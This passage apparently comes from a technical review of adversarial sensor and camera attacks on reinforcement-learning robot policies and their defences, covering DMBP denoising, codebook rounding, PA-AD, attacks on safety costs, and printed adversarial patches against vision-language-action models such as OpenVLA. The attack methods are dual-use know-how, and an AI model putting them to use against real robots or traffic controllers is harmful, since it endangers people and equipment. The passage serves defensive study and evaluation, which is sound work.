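| Robot and data | Budget | No attack | Random | Action difference | Min-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.05 | 95.8 | 16.3 → 84.2 | 4.7 → 65.4 | 18.0 → 88.2 |
| HalfCheetah, varied | 0.10 | 45.2 | 36.9 → 46.9 | 27.1 → 36.2 | 36.7 → 44.8 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.05 | 108.9 | 42.6 → 84.0 | 27.2 → 60.3 | 45.3 → 95.7 |
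| Hopper, varied | 0.10 | 80.9 | 20.6 → 65.4 | 6.1 → 64.3 | 11.8 → 80.5 |
| Walker2D, expert | 0.10 | 110.7 | 106.1 → 110.0 | 19.9 → 69.7 | 91.9 → 105.5 |
| Walker2D, varied | 0.15 | 84.7 | 51.2 → 83.6 | 8.8 → 70.8 | 21.7 → 76.4 |

DMBP recovered most of the lost score in nearly every case. Selecting the error made a large difference for the expert walker, whose score fell by less than 5 points under random errors but by 91 under the error, out of 20, that changed its action most.

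The action-difference attack did the most damage in every row, with and without the defence. In most of the RORL results, by contrast, min-Q was stronger under the same search. The difference is probably because Yang and Xu minimise Q(s′, π(s′)), the version whose error Zhang and colleagues had corrected in 2020. Their min-Q scores are therefore weak evidence of how DMBP would fare against a good critic-based attack.

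Yang and Xu tried DMBP with five offline methods, and it raised the score under the action-difference attack in all 30 combinations of method, robot and data. The smallest gain, from 36.8 to 37.1, was on the hopper with expert data, using Diffusion QL, a policy that generates its actions with a diffusion model. DMBP also helped RORL, which already smooths the policy. RORL's score on HalfCheetah with varied data rose from 22.5 to 62.3, close to the 66.7 it reached with no attack. But DMBP sometimes lowered scores under other attacks. Under min-Q, RORL's score on the hopper with expert data fell from 79.8 to 59.4, although scores varied widely between runs.

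How well the denoiser works also depends on the recorded data. On HalfCheetah with Gaussian noise of spread 0.10, TD3+BC with DMBP scored 44.3 when trained on varied data, almost its score without noise. When trained on expert data, it scored 47.5, about half its noise-free score of 95.8. The narrow range of expert data is again a likely reason.

A stronger attack than the ones in these tests may be possible. Twenty uniform draws find only about 30% of the largest possible change on the linear policy with 17 equal weights. Gradient search damaged RORL's walker far more than 50 draws did, and something similar could happen with DMBP. Its denoising chain is differentiable, so an attacker could run gradient search through it, averaging over several draws of the internal noise.

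DMBP's memory is also a new target for the attacker. An error that hardly changes the current action may still corrupt the stored estimate, and a series of small, consistent errors might gradually make the whole history inaccurate. An action-difference attack would find such errors only by chance, because it treats each step separately.

### Rounding each reading to a few values

*Vector quantisation* replaces an input with the nearest entry in a short list called a codebook. Luu and colleagues give every reading its own codebook, with 8 values per reading for Walker2D and Reacher and 16 for Hopper, Ant and the pendulum. During training, each value moves towards the readings closest to it, so the codebook adapts to the readings that occur. The policy trains only on rounded readings from the start, so this defence, unlike DMBP, can't simply be added to a finished policy. It adds about 5% to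 the training time of a SAC policy.

Suppose a reading has a standard deviation of 1 and is rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.5, so that the rounded value changes at 0.25, 0.75 and so on. If the true reading is 0.10, an error of 0.05 has no effect, because 0.10 and 0.15 both round to 0. But if the true reading is 0.24, the same error raises it to 0.29, which rounds to 0.5. The policy's input then changes by ten times the error.

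If the true reading is equally likely to lie anywhere between two boundaries, a random error of up to 0.01 has a 1% chance of crossing one. For 17 independent readings, the chance that none crosses a boundary, leaving the action unchanged, is 0.99¹⁷, or 84%. With errors of up to 0.05, that chance falls to 42%.

An adversary does better by looking for readings near a rounding boundary. At a budget of 0.05, each reading has a 20% chance of being within reach of one, so the adversary can make an average of 3.4 of the 17 readings jump. On the linear policy with weights of 0.1, the largest possible change in torque was 0.085 without rounding. With rounding, it averages about 0.12, because the readings that jump move much further, even though fewer of them move. The adversary can also push the torque in whichever direction more of the available jumps would move it.

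So rounding alone doesn't protect a linear policy from the best-chosen error. Luu and colleagues' theory doesn't establish protection either. They bound the loss of return by a constant times the largest distance, over all states, between the rounded true observation and the rounded perturbed one. Those states include ones in which every reading lies beside a rounding boundary, and there rounding increases the distance whenever the allowed values are further apart than the budget.

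A neural network may benefit from training on rounded readings. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, suggest that this is because nearly identical states often round to different values during training, so the policy can earn a high return only if it behaves stably across neighbouring values. Training on exact readings does not impose this requirement.

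Luu and colleagues measured robustness by scaling each return to a common range and averaging the results over increasing budgets. The table gives these scores with and without rounding, for SAC policies trained by trial and error and TD3+BC policies trained on medium data.

| Robot | Training | Random | Action difference | Min-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | SAC | 84.4 → 88.9 | 42.1 → 65.4 | 40.4 → 50.9 |
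| Hopper | SAC | 65.2 → 72.5 | 36.8 → 50.2 | 36.4 → 45.5 |
| Ant | SAC | 71.5 → 78.5 | 30.8 → 41.9 | 32.0 → 39.3 |
| Reacher | SAC | 99.2 → 99.3 | 94.9 → 97.2 | 95.3 → 96.9 |
| InvertedPendulum | SAC | 88.2 → 100 | 60.2 → 91.1 | 69.3 → 95.0 |
| Walker2D | TD3+BC | 82 → 83 | 57.7 → 70.7 | 38.4 → 47.8 |
| Hopper | TD3+BC | 53.8 → 52.2 | 43.7 → 44.2 | 21.0 → 27.6 |
| Ant | TD3+BC | 84.8 → 83.0 | 52.6 → 58.8 | 56.3 → 60.5 |

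Rounding raised every score under the two chosen attacks, and in all rows but one it helped more against the action-difference attack than against min-Q. Under the action-difference attack, the SAC walker scored 65.4 with learned codebooks but only 48.6 with evenly spaced values. Adding rounding to the 2020 smoothness penalty raised that walker's score from 66.3 to 77.5. On the pendulum, however, the combination scored 59.8 under min-Q, lower than the 69.3 of the policy with no defence.

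The offline gains are smaller. They are also slightly overstated, because Luu and colleagues tried several codebook sizes for each robot and, for the hopper at least, reported the best score.

### Ten gradient steps on a staircase

Luu and colleagues ran both chosen attacks with ten steps of projected gradient search. If the search used the true derivative of the rounding, it would stay at its starting point and do no more harm than a random error.

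Programmers usually avoid this problem with a *straight-through* gradient. They round the input when they compute the action, but treat the rounding as if it changed nothing when they compute the derivative. Luu and colleagues use this method inside the codebook module. They don't specify whether the attack's gradient also passed through the module this way or came from the bare network, so it is unclear whether the attack was adaptive. Either way, the search clearly had some gradient to follow, because the rounded SAC walker scored 65 under the action-difference attack and 89 under random errors.

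A search can stall even with a straight-through gradient. The action doesn't change until some reading crosses a boundary, so until then the gradient of the squared action difference is zero, as it is at the true observation. In the example with 17 readings and a budget of 0.05, this happens at 42% of random starting points. No number of steps will move the search from such a point, so it would return an action difference of zero, although only about 2% of observations (0.8¹⁷) have no reading within reach of a boundary.

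Another drawback of taking the derivative from the bare network is that the network has learned only from rounded readings, so its slope between two allowed values may be a poor guide to how the action changes at the next one.

Sampled search doesn't have either problem, and rounding makes it more effective on the linear policy. If four of the 17 readings are within reach of a rounding boundary, a corner draw, with every error at +ε or −ε, has a 1 in 16 chance of giving all four the sign that raises the torque most. The other 13 readings don't matter. Fifty draws include such a corner 96% of the time. Without rounding, 50 corner draws found only 59% of the maximum. Luu and colleagues' random attack uses a single draw, so it doesn't provide this check.

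An attacker who knows the codebooks can find the exact maximum action difference for a given observation. The policy's action depends only on the rounded observation, so the attacker can list every rounded observation within reach, about 22 on average in the example, and run the policy on each. The defender can use the same list to certify that maximum. This is impractical for Ant, whose 111 readings would usually allow far too many combinations.

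### Drifting sensors, integer chips and traffic lights

Later work has mostly applied these defences to other kinds of error and other machines. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) covers sensors with an offset that changes only between episodes, as after a poor calibration. Such an offset causes no sudden jumps within an episode, so it is hard to detect by comparing each reading with the previous ones.

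Their method, FORL, uses the changes between consecutive observations, which a constant offset doesn't affect. If a robot in a maze moves north for three steps and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall. A diffusion model proposes positions that fit the recent movements, and a forecast based on offsets from past episodes helps choose among them. In a large maze, TD3+BC scored 3.0 with no correction, 8.9 with the forecast alone, 12.5 with the forecast and DMBP, and 34.4 with FORL. In a smaller maze, adding DMBP to the forecast didn't improve the score (14.7, compared with 15.5 for the forecast alone).

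No adversary chose these offsets, but one could choose a constant offset inside the perturbation ball. Ada and colleagues also report that DMBP's number of denoising steps has to be set by hand for each size and type of noise. They tried several settings and reported the best for each environment, which a defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget couldn't do.

Liu, Yang and colleagues, who include both of DMBP's authors, instead apply diffusion models to corrupted training data in *ADG* (2025). They point out that DMBP needs clean recordings to learn from and can correct errors only after training. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) describes a simpler kind of cleaning, which averages three versions of the observation: one with small random noise added, one rebuilt by a shallow neural network, and one reduced to its main patterns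 of variation.

Kresse and Lampert rounded the readings, weights and internal values of SAC policies so the policies could run on small chips that handle integers efficiently. The walker and ant policies needed only 3 bits per reading, or eight possible values, to match full-precision policies. The HalfCheetah policy needed 8 bits, or 256 values. With Gaussian noise of up to half a standard deviation, the rounded policies did at least as well as the originals. Kresse and Lampert didn't search for harmful errors, so their result applies to ordinary sensor noise and not to an adversary who looks for the boundaries between rounded values.

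Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, adapt the DMBP approach to traffic lights. They train one model on several cities so that it can transfer to a new one, and they use a faster denoising method. Their attacker can query the signal controller but has no access to its gradients. They define the action-difference attack as comparing the controller's outputs on the true and perturbed observations without the recovery step, so the search does not account for the defence.

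In one simulated network in Jinan, this attack raised the average travel time to 455 seconds without a defence. The average was 282 seconds with MDRC and 301 with RobustLight, an earlier diffusion-based defence. With different traffic and a slightly larger budget, RobustLight did better, at 277 seconds compared with 298 for MDRC. MDRC takes about 28 milliseconds per estimate on a fast graphics processor. That is fast enough for traffic lights controlled once a second, but the simulated walker would have taken three more actions in that time.

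## Attacks aimed at reward or safety cost

Because an observation error can harm a robot only by changing its action, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, treat every observation attack as a change of policy. If the adversary sends h(s) in place of the observation s, the replacement policy is

π_h(s) = π(h(s))

The perturbation balls limit which replacement policies the adversary can produce, and the strongest attack produces the one with the lowest return. Because these robots have fewer motors than sensor readings, the adversary can search a smaller space by choosing the action first and then looking for a suitable observation error.

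MAD chooses the replacement action furthest from the original. Sun and colleagues prove a theorem that partly supports this choice for policies that choose at random among a finite number of actions. If the policy changes in only one state, and its action probabilities there shift gradually from the original ones to some other set, its value moves in only one direction or not at all. So if a partial shift lowers the return, the full shift lowers it at least as much, and the adversary loses nothing by going as far as the budget allows. The theorem doesn't show which way to shift the probabilities.

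A deterministic policy with continuous actions doesn't have even this property. As a steering command changes from 0 to 0.4, it passes through all the angles in between rather than shifting probability from one action to another. If a post stands slightly to the right of a car's path, the car hits it after a small steering error to the right but misses it after a large one.

### A trained component chooses the target action

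Sun and colleagues' attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), has a trained component called the *director* and a search called the *actor*. (This actor is unrelated to the policy network in DDPG.) Against a stochastic policy, the director proposes a direction, and the search pushes the action probabilities as far as it can in that direction. Against a deterministic policy with continuous actions, the director names a target action â instead, and the search tries to

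minimise ‖π(s′) − â‖ over all s′ in B(s)

If no observation error in the ball can produce the target action, the target works much like a direction, and the search moves the action as far towards it as possible. With a closer target, the director can specify a smaller change, such as turning just enough to hit the post.

At each time step, the attack does the following:

1. The director reads the true state and outputs a target action.
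2. The search takes one gradient step of size ε, using only the signs of the derivatives.
3. The policy acts on the perturbed observation.
4. The director receives the negative of the robot's reward.

The attacker needs the policy's weights for the search and many episodes to train the director with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Training took 2 million steps on most of the robots and 5 million on Ant.

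Sun and colleagues compared PA-AD with MAD, Robust Sarsa and SA-RL, their name for the learned adversary that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021. SA-RL outputs the perturbed observation directly. It doesn't need the policy's weights, but on Ant it must learn to choose 111 readings instead of 8 torques. The table gives mean returns over 50 episodes for undefended policies. Zhang and colleagues had trained these policies with PPO, and the policies ran deterministically in the tests.

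| Robot | Budget | No attack | Random | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2D | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

MAD reduced the return by 36% to 74%, and PA-AD reduced it by at least 82% on every robot. On Walker2D, MAD lowered the return by only 138 points more than random errors did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The negative returns for HalfCheetah and Ant suggest that the learned adversaries made these robots run backwards, which requires a consistent push in one direction.

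Sun and colleagues put more effort into some attacks than others. They report the strongest of 50 trained adversaries for PA-AD and the best of 30 critics for Robust Sarsa. A determined attacker would select in the same way, but MAD has nothing to train, so it didn't benefit from this selection.

The contrast is much greater for an ant trained with the smoothness penalty from 2020. It scored 4,292 without an attack, 4,662 under MAD and −1,296 under PA-AD. If MAD's search had found the largest possible action change in every state, PA-AD could not have moved the actions further, so the extra damage would have come entirely from which actions it caused, not how far it moved them. MAD's search may have missed some large changes, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of almost 6,000 points.

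Sun and colleagues also trained robots against PA-AD, alternately updating the robot and the adversary. The resulting ant scored 5,469 without an attack and 2,986 under PA-AD. An ant trained the same way against SA-RL scored 5,359 without an attack but only 220 under PA-AD.

### Choosing errors one at a time or planning ahead

Critic-based attacks such as min-Q use a critic's estimate of the return over the rest of the episode. The critic has learned the value of the policy without an attack, so its estimate for an action assumes that the sensors will be accurate from the next step on, even though the attacker intends to keep interfering.

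Sun and colleagues constructed small decision problems in which this assumption makes attacks miss the worst outcome. In a simplified version, a car comes to a fork. Its policy takes the left road, which is worth 9 points with accurate sensors, while the right road is worth 8. The left road runs beside a ditch, and an observation error can make the car drive into it and end with 0 points. On the right road, no error within the budget causes harm.

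An action-difference attack sends the car right, because that is the only way to change its action at the fork. The critic-based attack also sends it right, because 8 points is less than 9. Both leave the car with 8 points. An adversary that plans ahead leaves the observation at the fork unchanged, waits until the car reaches the ditch, and then makes it lose all 9 points. Leaving the observation unchanged is the best choice at the fork, but an action-difference attack can never choose it when it could change the action.

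Planning the errors is a reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's action at each step is the observation it sends, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. Both SA-RL and PA-AD solve a problem of this kind. For finite sets of states and actions, Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director in PA-AD produces the most damaging attack possible. With continuous readings and limited training, the director may be far from optimal.

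Comparing Robust Sarsa with PA-AD gives only a rough idea of how much planning adds, because the two attacks also search in different ways. The return under Robust Sarsa and PA-AD, respectively, was 794 and 160 on Hopper, and 268 and −2,580 on Ant. Robust Sarsa, whose critic accounts for direction, had already removed 95% of Ant's return, so most of PA-AD's further reduction came from making the robot lose points.

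### When more reward breaks the safety limit

In *safe reinforcement learning*, a robot receives a cost as well as a reward, such as one point for each step it spends outside a permitted area, and its expected total cost must stay below a fixed limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, looked for observation errors that would push that total above the limit.

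A policy is called *tempting* if it earns more reward than the best policy that obeys the safety-cost limit. Every tempting policy must break the limit, because no policy that obeys it can earn more than the best one that does. So if an attack makes the best safe policy earn more reward, the robot must have become unsafe. Such an attack is also hard to notice for an operator who monitors only task performance.

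In Liu and colleagues' Run tasks, a robot earns reward for progress between two boundary lines and incurs a cost if it crosses a line or exceeds a speed limit. Going faster earns more, so an error that makes the robot speed up raises both reward and cost. In the Circle tasks, the robot earns reward for following a circle that is wider than the permitted area.

The two attacks use separate critics for reward and cost:

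- The *maximum-reward attack* maximises Q_r(s, π(s′)), the estimated future reward after the misled action.
- The *maximum-cost attack* maximises Q_c(s, π(s′)), the estimated future cost.

Both choose each error separately with gradient steps, so they don't plan over the episode.

Liu and colleagues also show why a policy that is optimal under a cost limit has no safety margin. Suppose the limit is 5, one policy earns 100 points at a cost of 3, and a tempting policy earns 150 at a cost of 13. A robot that follows the tempting policy in one episode out of five, chosen at random, earns 110 on average at an average cost of 5. Mixing policies this way can raise the reward whenever the average cost is below the limit, so an optimal policy's average cost is at the limit.

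The trained robots did have some margin, with costs between 0 and 4.6 under a limit of 5. The guarantee for the maximum-reward attack doesn't strictly apply to them either, because an imperfect policy could earn more reward just by doing its task better. The experiments therefore do test the idea. The next table gives the mean cost, with the mean reward in brackets, for policies that draw their actions from a Gaussian distribution.

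| Task | Budget | No attack | Random | MAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 0.2 (561) | 16.7 (553) | 0.0 (501) | 184.0 (625) | 184.1 (625) |
| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 0.0 (346) | 20.5 (347) | 48.3 (351) | 79.0 (340) | 78.8 (359) |
| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 1.3 (703) | 2.2 (700) | 7.1 (692) | 65.6 (693) | 120.7 (714) |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 1.3 (447) | 29.6 (404) | 4.9 (181) | 38.6 (248) | 89.2 (296) |
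| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 4.6 (707) | 14.3 (659) | 42.0 (265) | 24.1 (153) | 20.0 (122) |
| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 4.5 (187) | 4.9 (184) | 4.9 (178) | 67.4 (186) | 80.6 (232) |

On Car-Run, which had episodes of 200 steps, the maximum-reward attack raised the reward by 11% and the cost from almost zero to 184. MAD lowered the reward by 11% and left the cost at zero. Across the six tasks, MAD pushed the average cost over the limit three times, while random errors did so four times.

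Liu and colleagues suggest that MAD often fails here because lowering the reward can keep a robot away from danger. For example, a car that keeps losing speed doesn't break a speed limit. They also tried a reward-minimising attack on four of the tasks. It lowered the reward by 12% to 57%, which would count as success if attacks were judged by lost reward, but the average cost never rose above 1.2 and the robots stayed within their limit.

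They then tried to improve MAD by attacking only in the riskiest tenth of states, ranked by a cost critic. They describe this version as more effective, but in their results that was true in only half of the tasks. It raised the cost on Car-Circle from 4.9 to 21.9, but on Drone-Run the cost was 1.8, compared with 48.3 under ordinary MAD. The drone may need many disturbances before it leaves the permitted area, and the restricted attack disturbs only one state in ten.

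Training for a steady action gave mixed protection. Adding the 2020 smoothness penalty reduced the cost under the maximum-cost attack from 184 to 14 on Car-Run, but raised it from 39 to 126 on Car-Circle. When Liu and colleagues instead trained the robots under the maximum-cost attack, the attack caused an average cost of no more than 3 on any task. This training made the robots more cautious, and Car-Circle's reward without an attack fell from 447 to 270.

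### Attacking some members of a team

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extends these attacks to several agents that work together under safety limits. The adversary alters the observations of only some of them, and the others may undo part of the damage by reacting to their teammates' behaviour.

The paper's MinMax Attack allows for this reaction. It first searches for target actions that remain harmful after the best small correction by the unattacked agents:

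max over a_M, min over ν, of Q(s, a_M, a_U + ν)

Here a_M stands for the actions of the attacked agents, a_U for the usual actions of the others, and ν for their limited correction. The attack then uses gradient steps to find observation errors that bring each attacked agent's action close to its target. This second stage is the same as in PA-AD, but the targets come from a critic instead of a trained director, so the attack doesn't plan over an episode. MinMax-C uses a cost critic and MinMax-R uses a reward critic.

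The table gives mean costs on a simulated robot-hand task in which three of the six agents are attacked with a budget of 0.06. Each row is one of four methods for training the team.

| Training method | No attack | Random | MAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward | MinMax-C | MinMax-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 97.6 | 122.6 | 117.9 | 129.8 | 122.5 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 9.4 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
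| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 16.2 | 20.8 | 15.8 | 26.3 | 23.6 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 39.7 | 42.2 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 50.1 |

MAD added no cost to the team trained with MAPPO-Lag, and it harmed the MACPO and HASAC-Lag teams less than random errors did. Against WCMASAC, it more than doubled the cost and did about as well as the maximum-reward attack.

Part of MAD's weakness could come from its search, since the published pseudocode starts at the true observation, where the gradient is zero. But the attack clearly changed some actions. In a second task, where six agents control a HalfCheetah, MAD often made the reward collapse as more agents were attacked. It still caused less safety cost than the attacks guided by a reward critic, which kept the reward up.

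The critic-based attacks weren't always much better than noise. On the MACPO team, MinMax-C reached a cost of 129.8, compared with 128.8 for random errors, and costs varied by more than 40 points between episodes. The main difference was in the reward, which random errors lowered from 526 to 497 and MinMax-C raised to 538. Only the random errors would therefore have shown up as worse performance.

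The paper also proves an upper limit on the extra cost from a single step of attack. The limit is proportional to the budget and to the square of the number of attacked agents, so attacking three agents instead of one multiplies it by nine. The measured costs grew more slowly. On MAPPO-Lag, MinMax-C's cost rose from 8.3 with one attacked agent to 21.4 with three. A larger budget didn't always help the attack. Against WCMASAC, both versions did best at a budget of about 0.06 when two or three agents were attacked.

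### The advantage of not needing a critic

Drone-Circle is the best example in favour of the action difference. MAD raised the drone's cost to 42, compared with 24 for the maximum-cost attack and 20 for the maximum-reward attack. However, the results varied widely between episodes, and the rewards suggest a problem with the critics. The maximum-reward attack was meant to raise the reward but cut it from 707 to 122. Its reward critic may have been inaccurate, or observation errors that each seemed likely to raise the reward may together have brought the drone into states it couldn't recover from.

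Liu and colleagues believe that results depend heavily on the quality of the critics. MAD doesn't use a critic, so a poor one can't weaken it. On Car-Circle, against a policy trained with CVPO, another safe learning method, MAD reached a cost of 49, compared with 52 for the maximum-reward attack and 98 for the maximum-cost attack.

Learned adversaries have a similar weakness because their training can fail. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL on Walker2D with 216 combinations of settings. Only one combination brought the return down to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the 4,472 earned without an attack. PA-AD was more reliable, but only about a fifth of its combinations brought the return below 2,000. A tester who tried only a few settings could easily have concluded that the robot was robust.

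MAD takes much less work to run than attacks that use a learned critic or adversary, because it has fewer settings and needs no training. A tester could run it first and treat the damage it does as a lower bound on the worst-case damage. A tester could also use it to detect a badly trained critic or adversary, since a well-trained one should do more damage than MAD.

### When the largest change is also the worst

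There is also a theoretical argument for maximising policy change. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, proved that for one kind of policy, an attacker can find the most harmful error at a given step using only the policy.

The theorem assumes an optimal stochastic policy that favours better actions according to the formula

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/μ) / Z

where μ is a positive number that sets how random the policy is, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

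Q(s, a) = μ log π(a|s) + μ log Z

Suppose an observation error changes the action probabilities to π′. The expected value of the robot's action is then

Σ π′(a) Q(s, a) = μ Σ π′(a) log π(a|s) + μ log Z

The last term is the same for every error, so the attacker can minimise the expected value by maximising −Σ π′(a) log π(a|s), the *cross-entropy* of the two policies. The attacker doesn't need a critic, because it can judge how good each action is by its probability under the original policy, and an action that the policy almost never takes must be a bad one.

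The result depends on using cross-entropy to measure the change. Suppose three actions have values of 10, 9 and 0, and μ is 2. The policy then takes them with probabilities of about 62%, 37.6% and 0.4%. One error makes the policy always take the second action, for an expected value of 9. Another makes it take the first action 85% of the time and the third 15% of the time, for an expected value of 8.5. The second error does more harm, and its cross-entropy is higher (1.23, compared with 0.98). But its Kullback–Leibler divergence (0.81, compared with 0.98) and total variation distance from the original policy are both lower, so an attacker using either of those measures would pick the less harmful error.

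Wang's attack is also "optimal" only in a narrow sense. It minimises the action value of the unattacked policy at each step separately, so it has the same limitation as other one-step attacks. At the fork in the earlier example, it would send the car down the safe road.

Wang tested the attack on three Atari games with policies trained by PPO. This attack and two older ones all almost disabled the undefended policies, so those results don't show which is strongest. On *Space Invaders*, against policies trained to resist attacks, it lowered the return significantly more than the others. One of the older attacks is designed to make the policy take the action with the lowest value. Wang inferred that action from the policy's own probabilities and didn't test whether a separate critic would have worked better.

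For a deterministic policy with a finite set of actions, the theorem's main advantage disappears. As μ approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the best action, and Wang notes that the attack then becomes one that aims for the worst action. But the attacker can no longer identify the worst action from the policy, because every action except the best has a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so every change of action looks equally large, and the attacker again needs a critic to tell the actions apart.

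More of the argument survives with continuous actions. Suppose a Gaussian policy with mean π(s) and a fixed covariance matrix Σ satisfies Wang's formula. The action values must then have the form

Q(s, a) = constant − (μ/2)(a − π(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − π(s))

This function peaks at the policy's mean action, and the loss from any other action is proportional to the weighted squared action difference that MAD maximises for Gaussian policies. In this case, the largest change that MAD can find is also the most harmful one for a single step.

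A deterministic policy that always chooses the top of such a bowl loses return in the same way, but it has no Σ to supply the weights. MAD then counts all motors equally, which is correct only if the bowl is equally steep in every direction. Suppose a walker's return falls by 10 times the squared change in torque at the knee that carries its weight, and by 0.5 times the squared change at an ankle in mid-swing. An error that changes the ankle's torque by 0.4 lowers return by 0.08 points, and one that changes the knee's torque by 0.2 lowers it by 0.4. An action-difference attack would choose the ankle error because it changes the action more, even though it lowers return by only a fifth as much.

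The policy's action must also be at the top of the bowl, and a trained policy is rarely exactly optimal. For example, if the best torque is 0.5 but the policy chooses 0.3, and the loss grows with the squared distance from the best torque, then an error that changes the torque to 0.7 does no harm, because 0.7 is just as far from 0.5. An error that changes it to −0.1 makes the loss nine times as large. Both errors have an action difference of 0.4, so MAD rates them equally. The same ambiguity may have kept the 2020 pendulum upright.

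For a deterministic policy, the equivalence therefore holds only if the policy's action is optimal, action values fall equally steeply in all directions from it, and the attacker ignores later steps. Checking the first two conditions would require a reliable critic to estimate the action values around the policy's choice.

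## Robot policies that act on camera images

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. The same action-difference objective can be used for such a policy, but independent sampling becomes very inefficient. On the linear policy with a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, the best of 50 uniform draws reached only 0.4% of the maximum action difference. Most published attacks on these models use gradients instead, and many add a visible patch to a small part of the image rather than a small error to every pixel.

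### The furthest end of each motor's range

OpenVLA, the model that most of these studies attack, controls a robot arm with seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each number into 256 bins, gives every bin a probability and picks the most probable one, so the policy is deterministic.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, introduced the *untargeted action discrepancy attack* (UADA) against this model. Neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so an error that merely changes the chosen bin may have no practical effect. UADA therefore works with the average of the bins weighted by their probabilities, ȳᵢ, which also gives the search a gradient to follow. It tries to

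minimise Σ (ȳᵢ − yᵢ*)²

where the sum runs over the attacked numbers, and yᵢ* is whichever end of the range lies further from the correct action. The correct action comes from a recorded demonstration.

UADA's objective has a preferred direction, which MAD's lacks. Suppose a movement can range from −1 (backwards) to 1 (forwards) and the correct value is 0.2. The further end is −1, so the attack pushes the hand backwards. Whenever the range is centred on zero, UADA opposes the correct movement, and the search has a nonzero slope to follow from the start.

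Like the smooth scores in the Atari attacks, however, the average can shift a lot without changing the action that the policy picks.

### One patch for every frame

UADA searches for a single patch that works across many images, instructions and tasks. The attacker pastes the patch into recorded images, rotates and skews it at random, and improves it with gradient steps. In the tests, the patch stays in the image for the whole episode. Sampled search in a ball instead chooses a new error at every time step and limits how much each reading can change. With a patch, the attacker can change the pixels it covers by any amount, but can't change the rest of the image or adjust the patch during the episode. The attacker can also print the patch and place it in front of the camera without tampering with the software.

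Wang, Han and colleagues tested the patches on LIBERO, four groups of simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 trials per group. They compared UADA with two other objectives. UMA lowers the probability of the correct bin, and UPA turns the hand's movement away from the correct direction. The table gives success rates for patches computed on real-world recordings and aimed at the hand's three position numbers. The discrepancy is the average change in those numbers as a share of the largest possible change.

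| Patch | Discrepancy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.7% | 88.4% | 79.2% | 53.7% |
| Random noise | – | 71.2% | 85.2% | 79.0% | 51.6% |
| UMA | 23.8% | 3.4% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| UPA | 26.9% | 4.4% | 43.0% | 42.8% | 27.2% |
| UADA | 27.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

UADA had the largest action discrepancy and caused the most failures, but UPA changed the actions more than UMA did and caused fewer failures. With patches computed on simulated recordings, UPA again had a larger discrepancy than UMA (14.5% compared with 11.4%) but a lower failure rate (89.7% compared with 99.5%).

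A robot can also fail without a large change in its action. In another test, Wang, Han and colleagues trained a patch to set all three position changes to zero, and every simulated task failed. If the correct movement is 0.1, stopping the hand changes the action by 0.1, while UADA would aim for a change of 1.1. *FreezeVLA* (2025) searches for small pixel changes, within a set limit, that make the robot stop whatever instruction it receives. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that image changes kept within strict size limits caused a near collapse in LIBERO performance.

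With a real arm, UADA's printed patch succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials, far less often than in simulation.

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) maximised the squared action difference without choosing an end of the range. A patch on the robot's arm made OpenVLA fail every LIBERO task, and patches that looked like small objects caused failure rates of 64% to 95%. But on average, random salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, made the robot fail more often (85% of the time) than the object patches did. These rates come from only five trials per task, and the noise covered the whole picture while each patch covered one small area, so the results don't show that searching for the error is useless.

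### A second arm in the picture

Wang, Han and colleagues noticed that some of their patches resembled the joints of a robot arm. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, found a likely reason. UADA's patch produced strong robot-like features in OpenVLA's vision network at the patch's location, as if a second robot were in the scene. They then pasted an ordinary picture of a second arm into the image, and this alone did almost as much damage as UADA.

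Their defence uses the arm's joint sensors and the camera's position to compute where the arm should appear in the image. If the model's visual features place the robot somewhere else, it masks the suspicious region. The table gives OpenVLA's success rates over 100 episodes per group.

| Attack | Defence | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 78% | 73% | 68% | 53% |
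| UADA | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UADA | Yes | 69% | 75% | 68% | 45% |
| Picture of a second arm | No | 6% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
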